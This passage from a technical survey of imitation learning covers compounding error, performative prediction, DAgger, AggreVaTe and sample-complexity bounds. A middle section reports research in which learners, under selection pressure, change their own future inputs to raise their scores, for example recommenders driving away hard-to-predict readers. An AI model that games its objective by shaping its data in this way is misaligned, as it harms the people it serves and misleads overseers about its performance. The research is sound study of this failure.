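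Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications, but their experiments couldn't test this. The standard benchmarks turned out to be in the easy regime, and plain cloning did so well on them that a correction could improve almost nothing.

### Distributions that depend on the deployed model

Another line of work builds the moving target into the problem from the start. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In place of one target they use a map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise, which they call the performative risk, is the model's average loss on the data it brings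 about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Imitation has the same form. The parameters θ define a policy, and D(θ) consists of the states that policy visits, labeled with the expert's actions. Imitation is a special case because θ changes only which states appear, whereas in general it can also change their labels. Perdomo and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as an instance of their framework.

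A model can be good in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk (PR) of all models. A performatively stable model is the best one for the distribution it induces, with that distribution held fixed, so retraining on fresh data would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + κθx, so the model's prediction shifts the coin's bias in the same direction, and κ sets how strongly.

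Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − κ) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2κ). With μ = κ = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. If the company starts from θ = 0 and keeps retraining, it gets 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value. It never reaches 0.33 because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the new model will change the data. The optimal model makes more extreme predictions because they push the coin towards one side, which makes it easier to predict.

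Retraining does not always converge. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. A model trained on zeros predicts 0, which produces ones, and the next model predicts 1, which produces zeros, so no stable model exists. To rule this out, they assume that if the model's parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most κ times that distance. They measure the distribution's movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

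The convergence result also requires two assumptions about the loss. It must curve upwards by at least *a* in every direction (strong convexity), and its gradient must change by at most *b* for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most κ*b*/*a*. If κ is below *a*/*b*, this factor is less than 1, so retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least this factor each round. If any one of the three conditions fails, there are examples in which retraining never converges.

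In a simulated credit-scoring task with 18,357 records, applicants adjusted some of their features to improve their scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when κ was small and failed to converge when it was large. A slower version that takes one gradient step per round also converged for small κ. None of the tested values met the theoretical condition for that version, so the condition was stricter than necessary in this task.

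A steering network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. According to the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), later work has extended the stability results to neural networks, and one variant adds a penalty that slows retraining and prevents large changes from one model to the next.

A similar result holds in imitation learning. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) analyses AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that trains on estimates of what each action will cost. Convergence again depends on a ratio, here between the policy's effect on the training problem and the curvature of the loss. Below 1, the sequence of policies converges. Above 1, the policies diverge on some problems and get worse from round to round. The last policy trained therefore has no guarantee if a small change in steering takes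 the car to very different places. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) places a condition on the training algorithm instead. It proves that an online algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. DAgger's guarantees also rest on this property.

Retraining may converge to a stable policy that is still bad. For example, suppose a road has a soft verge where any car that leaves the lane gets stuck, and the class Π contains two policies. The careful policy never errs in the lane but always picks the wrong action on the verge. The swerving policy leaves the lane with probability 0.1 per step, and on the verge it picks the expert's action half the time. Over 300 steps, the swerving policy spends about 97 per cent of its time on the verge. On the states it visits, it is wrong about 49 per cent of the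 time, while the careful policy would be wrong about 97 per cent of the time. Retraining on those states alone therefore returns the swerving policy in every round, although the careful policy would make no mistakes when it drives.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie near each other when the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, but their bound on the distance grows with κ. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which κ is small enough for retraining to converge, but it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

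### Drift from error and shift that training rewards

The optimal model for the coin improves its score by changing the data. When a cloned car changes its data by sliding onto the shoulder, its measured error gets worse. Both are examples of auto-induced distributional shift, the term Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Snow on the road is an ordinary shift because it would have fallen anyway. They focus on shifts that improve the score. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by learning its readers' tastes, but also by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

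An incentive for a learner to change the states it encounters is present if doing so would raise performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn to do it, and pursued if the learner actually does it. Behaviour cloning creates no such incentive, because the recordings stay the same whatever the learner does. The incentive is present once the learner's own runs supply the training data. For example, a policy could lower its disagreement with the expert by parking on the shoulder, if the expert's action there is always the same and easy to copy. Repeated retraining tends to hide the incentive, because each round holds the states fixed and does not reward the learner for changing them.

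Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner acts on an incentive to change its own future inputs. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable at the next step and therefore easier to predict. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. The designers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect.

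Ordinary training passed both tests. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the results. Although the loss and the rewards were the same as before, the learners then often sacrificed present performance to make later steps easier, especially in large populations. The outer loop compared learners by results that their earlier behaviour had influenced, so it selected those that had changed their surroundings to their advantage. An outer loop isn't always necessary, since Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even with no weight on future rewards.

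These tests did not involve imitation, but interactive imitation has a similar selection step when engineers train a series of policies and keep the one with the lowest error on its own drives. Whether that step favours policies that steer toward easy states is an open question. Any such effect probably matters less with a handful of candidates than with a large population under repeated selection.

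A better learner can be expected to reduce one kind of shift and increase the other. A more accurate copy drifts less, as the bound on δ_t implies. But in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, population-based training increased the shift in readers and their interests only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Among weaker ones, it caused less shift than ordinary training did. The simulation had such shifts built in, so it shows that selection can speed them up but gives little evidence of how large they are on real platforms.

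One attempted remedy moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This brought the behaviour in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with ten learners and selection at every step the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy did not work well in the simulated news service.

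## Guarantees from training on the states the learner visits

The T²ε bound uses only the learner's error on the expert's states, so it has to assume the worst about everything after the first mistake. A policy whose error is small on the states it visits itself has a better guarantee. Ross and colleagues proved it in their DAgger paper, extending a result that Ross and Bagnell had published the year before. Let ε now be the probability that π disagrees with the expert on π's own states, d_π, and let u be the recovery cost. Then

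J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The expert's cost-to-go, Q*_t(s, a), is the expected cost from step t to the end if the car takes action a in state s at step t and the expert drives from then on. The recovery cost u is the largest amount by which Q*_t(s, a) can exceed the cost-to-go of the expert's own action in s, over all steps, all actions and all states the learner can reach.

### Replacing the expert one step at a time

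The proof compares T + 1 drives, numbered 0 to T. In drive k, the learner chooses the first k actions and the expert chooses the rest. Drive 0 is entirely the expert's, with cost J(π*), and drive T is entirely the learner's, with cost J(π).

1. Compare drive t − 1 with drive t. The learner chooses the first t − 1 actions in both, so the state at step t has the same distribution, d_π^t, in both.
2. At step t, the expert acts in drive t − 1 and the learner acts in drive t. From step t + 1 onward the expert acts in both.
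3. The two actions at step t differ with probability ε_t, the learner's error at that step on its own states. If they differ, drive t costs at most u more. Its expected cost is therefore at most uε_t higher.
4. Adding up the T comparisons gives J(π) − J(π*) ≤ u(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = uTε.

The same method gives the T²ε bound if the expert drives first and the learner finishes. Each comparison is then made in states the expert visits, so ε is the learner's error in those states. But after a wrong action, the learner drives the rest of the way, which can add up to T to the cost.

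If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over. The extra cost is then at most Tε. On the two-state road, where the clone errs on 69 per cent of its own steps, this bound equals the true total of about 206.

For other costs, u depends on how quickly the expert can undo a mistake. If every step outside the lane costs 1 and the expert needs three steps to get back, u is about 3, however long the drive. Ross and colleagues also give a more general condition: u stays bounded if the influence of the state in which the expert takes over fades quickly as the expert drives. If that influence halves at every step, for example, the extra costs add up to roughly 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. But if the car slides into a ditch at the first step and no driver can get it out, u is about T, and uTε is no better than T²ε.

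The theorem holds for any policy, including a badly trained clone, but does not show how to find a policy with a small error on the states it visits.

### Forward training and SMILe

Like the step-by-step version of ALICE, Ross and Bagnell's forward training uses a separate policy for each time step, but the expert labels new states during training. At round t, the policies already trained for steps 1 to t − 1 drive the car, the expert labels the states they reach at step t, and a supervised learning algorithm fits π_t to those labels. Because the earlier policies do not change afterward, the training error of π_t equals its error on the states it will visit, apart from sampling error, and the uTε theorem applies.

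The guarantee depends on which states ε is measured on. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) states it with ε measured on the expert's states, which cannot be right. In the three-state task, u is 1, so this bound would limit the extra cost to Tε, but a learner that must take the same action in s₁ and s₂ can have an extra cost of T²ε.

When u is as large as T, forward training has no better guarantee than cloning. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) uses this worst case, a loss of εT², and shows that the expert need not label every state. At each step, an active learning algorithm, which chooses which examples are labelled, can replace the ordinary learning algorithm. The total chance of failure is at most δ if each of the T steps fails with probability at most δ/T.

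Training a separate policy for each time step takes many drives. If each policy needs 100 labelled states and every round starts from fresh drives, a 300-step task takes 30,000 drives, with each drive yielding only one training example. Training also can't stop early, because a car with policies for only the first 200 steps has no policy for step 201.

Ross and Bagnell's other method, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), trains a single policy that works at every step. The policy is a mixture, and at each step it draws at random which of its members will act. It starts as the expert alone. In round n, the company trains a new policy π̂_n on the states that the current mixture visits, then moves a share α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of the decisions from the expert to π̂_n:

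π_n = π_{n−1} + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹(π̂_n − π*)

After n rounds, the expert makes each decision with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. When training stops, the algorithm drops the expert and rescales the other policies' probabilities to sum to 1.

The step size α has to be small because the training states come from the old mixture. A new member with a share of at most α has at most a Tα chance of acting during a drive, so the distributions of states under the old and new mixtures differ by at most Tα. *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction* (2016) notes that such a bound is informative only if the step size is below 1/T. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee of nearly linear growth requires much smaller steps, with α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T. With both constants set to 1, a 300-step drive needs steps of 1/90,000 and about 513,000 rounds. SMILe builds on SEARN, an earlier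 method for predicting sequences, whose guarantee uses steps of order 1/T³, according to Attia and Dayan.

In practice people take far larger steps. Ross and colleagues ran SMILe with α = 0.1 for 20 rounds. Earlier policies have larger shares of the final mixture. With these settings the first, a plain behaviour clone trained on the expert's own drives, makes 11 per cent of the decisions. Ross and colleagues attribute SMILe's remaining falls in the kart game partly to choosing at random among policies, some of them poor.

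### DAgger

DAgger produces a single deterministic policy and keeps all the data it collects. Its steps are:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁ from the class Π.
2. In round i, drive the car with a mixture π_i. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability β_i and the action of π̂_i otherwise.
3. Record every state on these drives and ask the expert to label each one with the right action, whoever was driving at the time.
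4. Add the labelled states to D, and keep those from all earlier rounds.
5. Train π̂_{i+1} on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
6. After N rounds, return whichever of the policies π̂₁, …, π̂_N does best in validation.

Most users set β₁ = 1, so the first round amounts to behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on and the learner drives alone. The alternative is to shrink β gradually, for instance by half each round, because the first few policies make many mistakes and would otherwise fill D with states that later policies never visit. The analysis only requires the average of the β_i to approach zero.

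On the two-state road, the clone from round 1 drives in round 2, and the expert labels all the shoulder states it visits "steer back". Suppose the next policy learns to steer back but still swerves at one step in 100. It spends one step on the shoulder after each swerve instead of the rest of the drive, and makes about 3 mistakes in 300 steps rather than 206.

### No-regret online learning

The proof that this works in general comes from online learning, a theory of repeated decisions that makes no assumption about where the data come from. In each round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i. It then sees a loss function ℓ_i, which assigns a loss to every policy it could have chosen. Its own loss for the round is ℓ_i(π_i). An opponent who knows the learner's method may choose the loss functions.

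No method can promise a small loss against such an opponent. The theory instead compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, the one that would have had the lowest total loss if the learner had used it in every round. The average regret is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

A method is no-regret if γ_N has a limit of zero or less as N grows, whatever the loss functions are.

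The simplest method is Follow-The-Leader, which picks whatever would have done best in all rounds so far. Suppose the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to the opponent's number. Follow-The-Leader then guesses the average of the opponent's past numbers. The i-th number moves this average by at most 1/i, so the opponent can exploit the learner less and less. The total regret over N rounds is at most 2(1 + ln N), so the average regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.016.

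Follow-The-Leader can also fail badly. Suppose there are two options, and in every round the opponent gives a loss of 1 to the current leader and 0 to the other. The learner has a loss of 1 every round, while sticking to either option would have given that loss in only about half the rounds, so the average regret stays at about ½. In the guessing game the loss is strongly convex, so the leader moves a little at a time, but here the leader jumps from one option to the other. This is why Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss for DAgger, although their proof works with any no-regret method.

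In DAgger, ℓ_i(π) is the average loss of policy π on the states from round i:

ℓ_i(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_{π_i}

Training on all of D is Follow-The-Leader. The opponent is the car, which visits new states whenever the policy changes. Unlike a bound for a fixed target, a regret bound still applies, because it holds for every sequence of loss functions, including one that depends on the learner's choices.

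### The proof of DAgger's guarantee

Let ε_N be the average loss of the best policy in hindsight, the second term in the regret formula. Suppose first that the expert labels states but never takes control, so π_i = π̂_i.

1. The learner's loss in round i, ℓ_i(π̂_i), is the error of π̂_i on its own states, since π̂_i was driving.
2. By the definition of regret, the average of these errors over N rounds is ε_N + γ_N.
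3. The smallest of N numbers is never above their average. At least one policy in the sequence therefore has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.
4. The uTε theorem applies to that policy, because the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. Its extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N).

With a strongly convex loss, γ_N shrinks like 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. After a number of rounds proportional to uT, again apart from logarithms, uTγ_N is no more than a constant, and

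J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The logarithms and constants can matter. If regret fell only as fast as the limit in the guessing game, a 300-step task with u = 1 would need about 5,800 rounds to bring uTγ_N down to 1. Ross and colleagues got good results with 20 rounds in their experiments, which the theorem allows but does not explain.

When the expert chooses some of the actions, the policy π̂_i trains on states the mixture visits but must later act without the expert. With probability (1 − β_i)^T, the expert takes no action in a T-step run, and the run is then distributed exactly as if π̂_i had acted alone. The two state distributions are therefore at most 1 − (1 − β_i)^T apart in total variation, which is at most Tβ_i. Ross and colleagues state the lemma with 2Tβ_i because they use the L1 distance, which omits the factor of one half.

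For losses between 0 and 1, the gap between the error of π̂_i on its own states and its error on the mixture's states is therefore at most Tβ_i, or 1 if that is smaller. The average of these bounds over the N rounds is the penalty for the expert's help. For a 300-step drive where β starts at 1 and halves each round, the first nine rounds contribute 1 each and the later ones add about 1.2 in total, so the penalty is about 10/N. The published theorem has twice this penalty because it lacks the factor of one half. If the expert drives only in the first round, the penalty is 1/N.

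So far the proof has assumed that the company knows the exact loss on the states of each mixture, as if it could drive forever in every round. With m drives per round, it sees only an estimate. But it chooses π̂_i before the drives of round i take place, so those drives are a fair test, and the errors in the estimates average zero given everything that came before. A standard inequality for such sequences, due to Azuma and Hoeffding, limits their average. With probability at least 1 − δ, some policy in the sequence has an error on its own states of at most

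ε̂_N + γ_N + (penalty for the expert's help) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN))

where ε̂_N is the loss of the best policy in hindsight on the recorded states, and γ_N is now the regret on those states. A company that trains well can read ε̂_N off its final training run. The size of the class Π doesn't appear separately and matters only through the regret.

The company needs about 540,000 drives to bring the last term down to 1/T for a 300-step task with δ = 0.05. For the guarantee on cost, the number of drives grows with u²T². Ross and colleagues suggest that using the strong convexity of the loss might reduce the number needed for the guarantee on error to something of order T log(T/δ), which is about 2,600 here if the constant is 1.

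### What ε_N leaves out

DAgger's bound, uTε_N, is lower than behaviour cloning's bound, T²ε, only if ε_N is less than Tε/u. People often conclude from the two bounds that interaction replaces a factor of T with u, which would be true only if ε and ε_N were equal. ε is the cloned policy's error on the expert's states, while ε_N is the lowest error that a single policy in Π can achieve on all the states the learner visited during training. Those states include the ditches and road shoulders it reached in the first few rounds, where the right action may be much harder to learn. For a 300-step drive, DAgger's bound is lower if ε_N is less than 300 times ε when u = 1, but ε_N must be less than three times ε when u = 100.

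Both guarantees are also only upper bounds. Swamy and colleagues (2021) derived lower bounds to compare learners that have only recordings with learners that also have an interactive expert or a simulator. According to the summary in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the interactive learners can reach better policies.

On the road with the soft verge, retraining kept returning the swerving policy, although the careful policy would have made no mistakes. DAgger does the same if it starts with the swerving policy driving without help from the expert. The average regret is then zero and ε_N is about 0.49. The theorem holds, but its bound is about 146 mistakes in 300 steps when u = 1.

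Starting with the expert's own drives (β₁ = 1) prevents the failure on this road, because the first round then selects the careful policy, which never visits the verge. In general, though, DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the policy that has the lowest loss on the states the learner visited, which need not be the policy in Π that drives best. *Physical AI* also stresses that the bounds depend on the loss achievable at visited states. If Π contains the expert, ε_N is zero for the 0-1 loss, but otherwise it can be large.

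The guarantee also doesn't cover every policy in the sequence. Training can produce a good policy in round 12 and a worse one in round 13, so the company has to choose among them. It can test each policy on that policy's own drives and pick the one with the lowest error. If the learner drives alone from the second round on, the labelled drives already provide this test, because the expert labels each policy's drives before the next round of training uses them. However, the lowest of many noisy scores is too optimistic, so it is worth testing the chosen policy again on new drives. The company could instead pick a policy from the sequence at random before each drive and use it for the whole drive. Ross and colleagues point out that this has the same guarantee on average, without any testing. Some drives will then use the bad policies.

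### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives an example of how this can fail, in which a car drives on a road along a cliff. If the car goes straight over the edge, the expert's label from then on is always "go straight", which is very easy to copy. A policy that goes over the edge at once can therefore disagree with the expert less often than one that stays on the road and makes small errors.

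Their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the cost of an action instead of on agreement. In each drive:

1. The current policy drives up to a random step t.
2. The car tries some action a, for example one chosen at random.
3. The expert drives from step t + 1 to the end, and the company records the total cost Q from step t onward.

Each drive adds one example (s, t, a, Q) to the dataset. The next policy is the one that chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost across all the examples so far. As in DAgger, any no-regret method can be used for training.

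The step-by-step proof of the uTε theorem shows why this helps. The extra cost J(π) − J(π*) is exactly the sum, over the T steps, of how much the learner's action adds to the expert's cost-to-go. DAgger's analysis replaces each of these amounts with u whenever the two actions differ. AggreVaTe minimises the amounts themselves. Its guarantee is

J(π̄) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret)

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Here π̄ picks one policy from the sequence at random for each drive, ε_regret is the average regret, and ε_class is how far the best policy in hindsight falls short of choosing the cheapest action in every state. The recovery cost u no longer appears.

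Suppose every policy in Π makes at least one of two errors. One is turning slightly late at 5 per cent of steps, which adds 0.1 to the cost each time, and the other is taking the wrong exit at 1 per cent of steps, which adds 50 each time. DAgger favours the policy that takes wrong exits, because it disagrees with the expert less often. Over 300 steps, the wrong exits add 150 to the cost, while the late turns would add only 1.5.

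AggreVaTe needs more data than DAgger. A 300-step drive gives DAgger 300 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one cost estimate. If AggreVaTe tries actions at random and fits the costs by least squares, Ross and Bagnell's finite-sample bound also includes the square root of the number of actions and the square root of the fitting error, which makes the bound shrink slowly. They suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. The problem is less serious for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence, because a program that knows the correct labels can often calculate the cost-to-go quickly.

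Training on the expert's cost-to-go can also produce a bad policy. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short, narrow road with cliffs on either side and a longer, safe road lead to the same place. The expert drives the short road safely, but every policy in Π would fall off it, while some could manage the long one. AggreVaTe estimates the cost of each road as if the expert would drive it, so the learner takes the short one. The bound still holds because ε_class is large, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner avoids the cliffs.

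One way around this is to have the expert drive up to step t and the learner finish, so that the recorded costs are the learner's own. Ross and Bagnell prove that the learned policy is about as good as any policy in Π that visits states similar to those the expert visited. In the cliff example, this doesn't guarantee that the learner takes the safe road, because the expert never drives on it.

### An expert on call and a learner that errs

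All these methods need an expert who can say what to do in any state the learner reaches. This is easy if the expert is a program. In the Mario experiments of Ross and colleagues, the expert was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state, and it could label thousands of states per round. A human expert would have to provide 6,000 labels for 20 rounds with one 300-step drive per round. The person would have to choose each action while the car does something else, without the feedback a driver normally gets from the wheel. Mixing the expert's actions with the policy's does not solve this. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections.

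The learner must also be free to make mistakes while it trains. The training data includes labels for the shoulder only because the clone drove onto it. This is harmless on a race track in a video game, but a real car may hit something. Where u is large, the most useful training states are also the most dangerous to collect.

Several variants of DAgger try to reduce one or both costs. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), SafeDAgger decides when to ask the expert using a model that predicts safety, while EnsembleDAgger uses the uncertainty of several trained policies. In HG-DAgger, the human takes over when the car enters an unsafe state and hands back control once it is safe. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) says that HG-DAgger doesn't interrupt the expert during a correction because this could make the driving worse.

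The theorem applies less directly to these variants, because it requires the expert's share of the driving to fall to zero. If the expert takes over in a fraction p of the drives, the reasoning in the Tβ lemma shows that the distributions of supervised and unsupervised states differ by at most p in total variation. With takeovers in half the drives, a policy with an error rate of 1 per cent under supervision could have an error rate as high as 51 per cent alone. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* reports that human-gated methods nevertheless tend to do well in experiments, even though long stretches of expert driving may take the system far from the states the policy would visit.

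DART adds noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so the recordings include small mistakes and the expert's corrections without the learner taking control. This works to the extent that the noise resembles the mistakes the learner will later make, which can't be known until a learner has been trained.

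## How many demonstrations are needed

Every bound so far is on the clone's cost, given its per-step error ε. A company planning its recordings needs to know how many drives to record before the clone drives well. One way to work this out is to find how fast ε falls as the number of recorded drives, n, grows, and then substitute the result into T²ε. This gives a valid bound, but it combines the worst cases of two separate parts of the argument, and the policy that is worst for one part need not be worst for the other. Whether the bound is too pessimistic depends mostly on whether the clone uses the same policy at every time step.

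### A separate action for every state and step

Suppose the task has |S| possible states, and the clone keeps a table with one action for each state at each time step. The expert always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. The clone copies the expert's action for every state and step that appears in the recordings and guesses the rest, so it can err only on the guesses.

If the expert is in a certain state at step t with probability p, all n drives miss that state with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the clone's expected error at step t. This bound is small for states the expert visits often, because the recordings almost certainly include them, and for states it hardly ever visits, because a gap there does little harm. The bound is largest when p is close to 1/n, where it is about 0.37/n. Summing over all states, ε is on average at most 0.37|S|/n,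 so T²ε is on average at most of order |S|T²/n.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves this bound for cloning and also shows that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For every learner there is a task with a deterministic expert where the expected extra cost is of order |S|T²/n or T, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 states (|S|) and 300 steps (T), and constants dropped, reducing the expected extra cost to 3 takes 30 million demonstrations. If the cost grew only linearly with T, 100,000 would be enough.

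The lower bound comes from states the learner has never seen. In those states it doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it can only guess. A simple driving task shows how the errors from guessing add up. At every step, the car is either in one common state or in one of K rare states, each of which has probability 1/n. A fair coin flip decides which of two actions is right, separately for each state and time step. If the car takes the right action, its next state is a fresh draw from the same distribution. If it takes the wrong one, it lands in a ditch and incurs a loss of 1 per step until the end.

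The probability that none of the n drives visits a given rare state at a given step is 0.37. At each step, the clone reaches an unrecorded state with probability 0.37K/n, and it guesses wrong in half of these cases. A wrong guess loses all the remaining steps, T/2 on average. As long as wrong guesses are rare, the expected extra loss is about 0.18K/n × T × T/2, or 0.09KT²/n steps.

Being able to query the expert does not help in this task. An interactive learner with n drives can avoid the ditch by asking the expert before each action, but it still sees only one state per step in each drive, drawn from the same distribution as in the recordings, so it collects no more labels for step t than the recordings contain. Deliberately taking a wrong action only leads to the ditch, where there is nothing useful to learn. The result is consistent with DAgger's uTε guarantee, because u is about T in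 this task.

If the expert varies its actions, the clone can choose each action in a state with the frequency seen in the demonstrations. These frequencies approach the expert's probabilities slowly, with a total variation distance of order √(|A|/n) for |A| actions, so the T²ε argument gives a poor rate. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* obtains an expected gap of order |S|T² log(n)/n, which does not depend on |A|. Because the frequencies are correct on average, the clone's expected cost equals the expert's as long as a trajectory stays within demonstrated states. The gap comes only from trajectories that reach a state missing from the demonstrations.

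### When the learner knows the dynamics

A company with an accurate simulator knows the transition rule P and the distribution of starting states, although it still doesn't know what the expert would do in unrecorded states. The same paper gives an algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD:

1. Split the recordings at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action wherever the first half shows one.
3. In the second half, find the drives that pass through a state missing from the first half. Count how often they reach each state and action from that point on.
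4. Use P to calculate the same frequencies for every policy allowed by step 2, and choose the policy that comes closest.

The second half of the recordings shows where the expert tends to end up after passing through an unfamiliar state, though the recordings don't show the right action in every such state. The learner can choose actions that lead to the same places.

For a deterministic expert, the expected extra cost is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/n. With T = 300, T^(3/2) is about 5,200 and T² is 90,000, so the company needs about one-seventeenth as many drives. A second upper bound, T√(|S|/n), grows only linearly with T but shrinks more slowly as the number of recordings n increases. The paper's lower bound for this setting is of order |S|T/n. So in the worst case, for policies of this kind, an accurate simulator helps more than being able to query an expert.

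MIMIC-MD is hard to run exactly because step 4 requires minimising a function built from polynomials of degree T. An approximate solution is enough, with its error added to the bound, and an approximate simulator also works. Maximum likelihood, the usual training principle, does not achieve this rate. It chooses the policy that makes the recordings most probable, but that probability does not depend on what the policy does in unrecorded states, so all policies that copy the recordings score equally.

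### Counting bad drives instead of wrong steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed a factor of T by analysing whole drives. They assume that the class Π is finite and contains the expert, and that the expert is deterministic. The total cost of a drive lies between 0 and R, where R is at most T if each step costs at most 1. Behaviour cloning with the log loss then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

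J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon T appears only through R and possibly through the size of Π. The proof is easiest to follow when every policy in Π is deterministic. A drive is bad if the learner would disagree with the expert at one or more steps, and ρ is the probability of a bad drive.

1. Run the expert's car and the learner's car side by side, with the same gusts. If the learner never disagrees, both cars pay the same. Otherwise the learner pays at most R more. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Rρ.
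2. The probability ρ is the same on the expert's drives and on the learner's drives. The two cars are in the same state until the first disagreement, so either both drives contain a disagreement or neither does.
3. Because Π contains the expert, training can find a policy that matches the expert at every recorded step. A policy with bad-drive probability ρ passes this test on n independent drives with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn).
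4. Add up these chances over all the policies in Π. The probability that any policy with ρ above ln(|Π|/δ)/n passes the test is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is therefore at most R·ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Foster and colleagues regard the symmetry in step 2 as perhaps the most critical part. The per-step error lacks this symmetry. On the two-state road, the clone's per-step error was far higher on the states it visited itself than on the states the expert visited.

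If Π also contains stochastic policies, requiring an exact match with the recorded actions is too strict, so the learner minimises the log loss instead. The probability that a policy produces a given recorded drive is the product of the transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy, and the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. Minimising the summed log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded drives most probable.

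Standard theory for such estimates bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible drives, where p and q are a drive's probabilities under the two policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n. When the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most four times the distance, so the bound on ρ shrinks like 1/n. Using the total variation distance instead would give a bound that shrinks only like 1/√n.

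### The factor T in the older bound

Suppose T = R = 100, ln|Π| = 10 (about 22,000 policies) and n = 1,000 recorded drives, and drop all constants. The older analysis bounds ε by ln|Π|/n = 0.01 and multiplies by RT, which gives 100. This is the largest possible total cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. DAgger with u = 1 and 1,000 labelled drives has the bound uT·ln|Π|/n = 1. Cloning with the log loss has the bound R·ln|Π|/n, which is also 1. With the constants restored and δ = 0.05, the log-loss bound is about 11.

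The older route goes wrong because its two steps assume different policies. The recordings limit the share of bad drives to about 1 in 100. A policy that is wrong at every step of its bad drives then has ε = 0.01, so the recordings can only guarantee that ε is at most about 0.01. But a policy whose true cost is T²ε makes one early mistake in a bad drive and incurs cost from then until the end. If it had ε = 0.01, it would make such a mistake in every drive of 100 steps, and the first recording would have ruled it out. A policy of this kind that is consistent with 1,000 recordings has ε of about 0.0001, which makes T²ε about 1.

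The analysis also explains why ideal training would not select the clone from the two-state road. The clone holds straight with probability 0.99 at each step, so it assigns a recorded 300-step drive a probability of about 0.05. A policy that always holds straight assigns the same drive a probability of 1. After ten drives, the recordings are about 10¹³ times more probable under the steady policy, so minimizing the log loss selects that policy over the clone if Π contains it.

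### How exact the training must be

Real training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Foster and colleagues find that if cloning with the 0-1 loss ends up ε above the minimum, this can add RTε to the gap in reward between the policy and the expert. With the log loss, the corresponding term is only of order Rε. They count this as an advantage of the log loss, since the 0-1 loss matches the log loss's guarantee only when training is exact and every policy in Π is deterministic.

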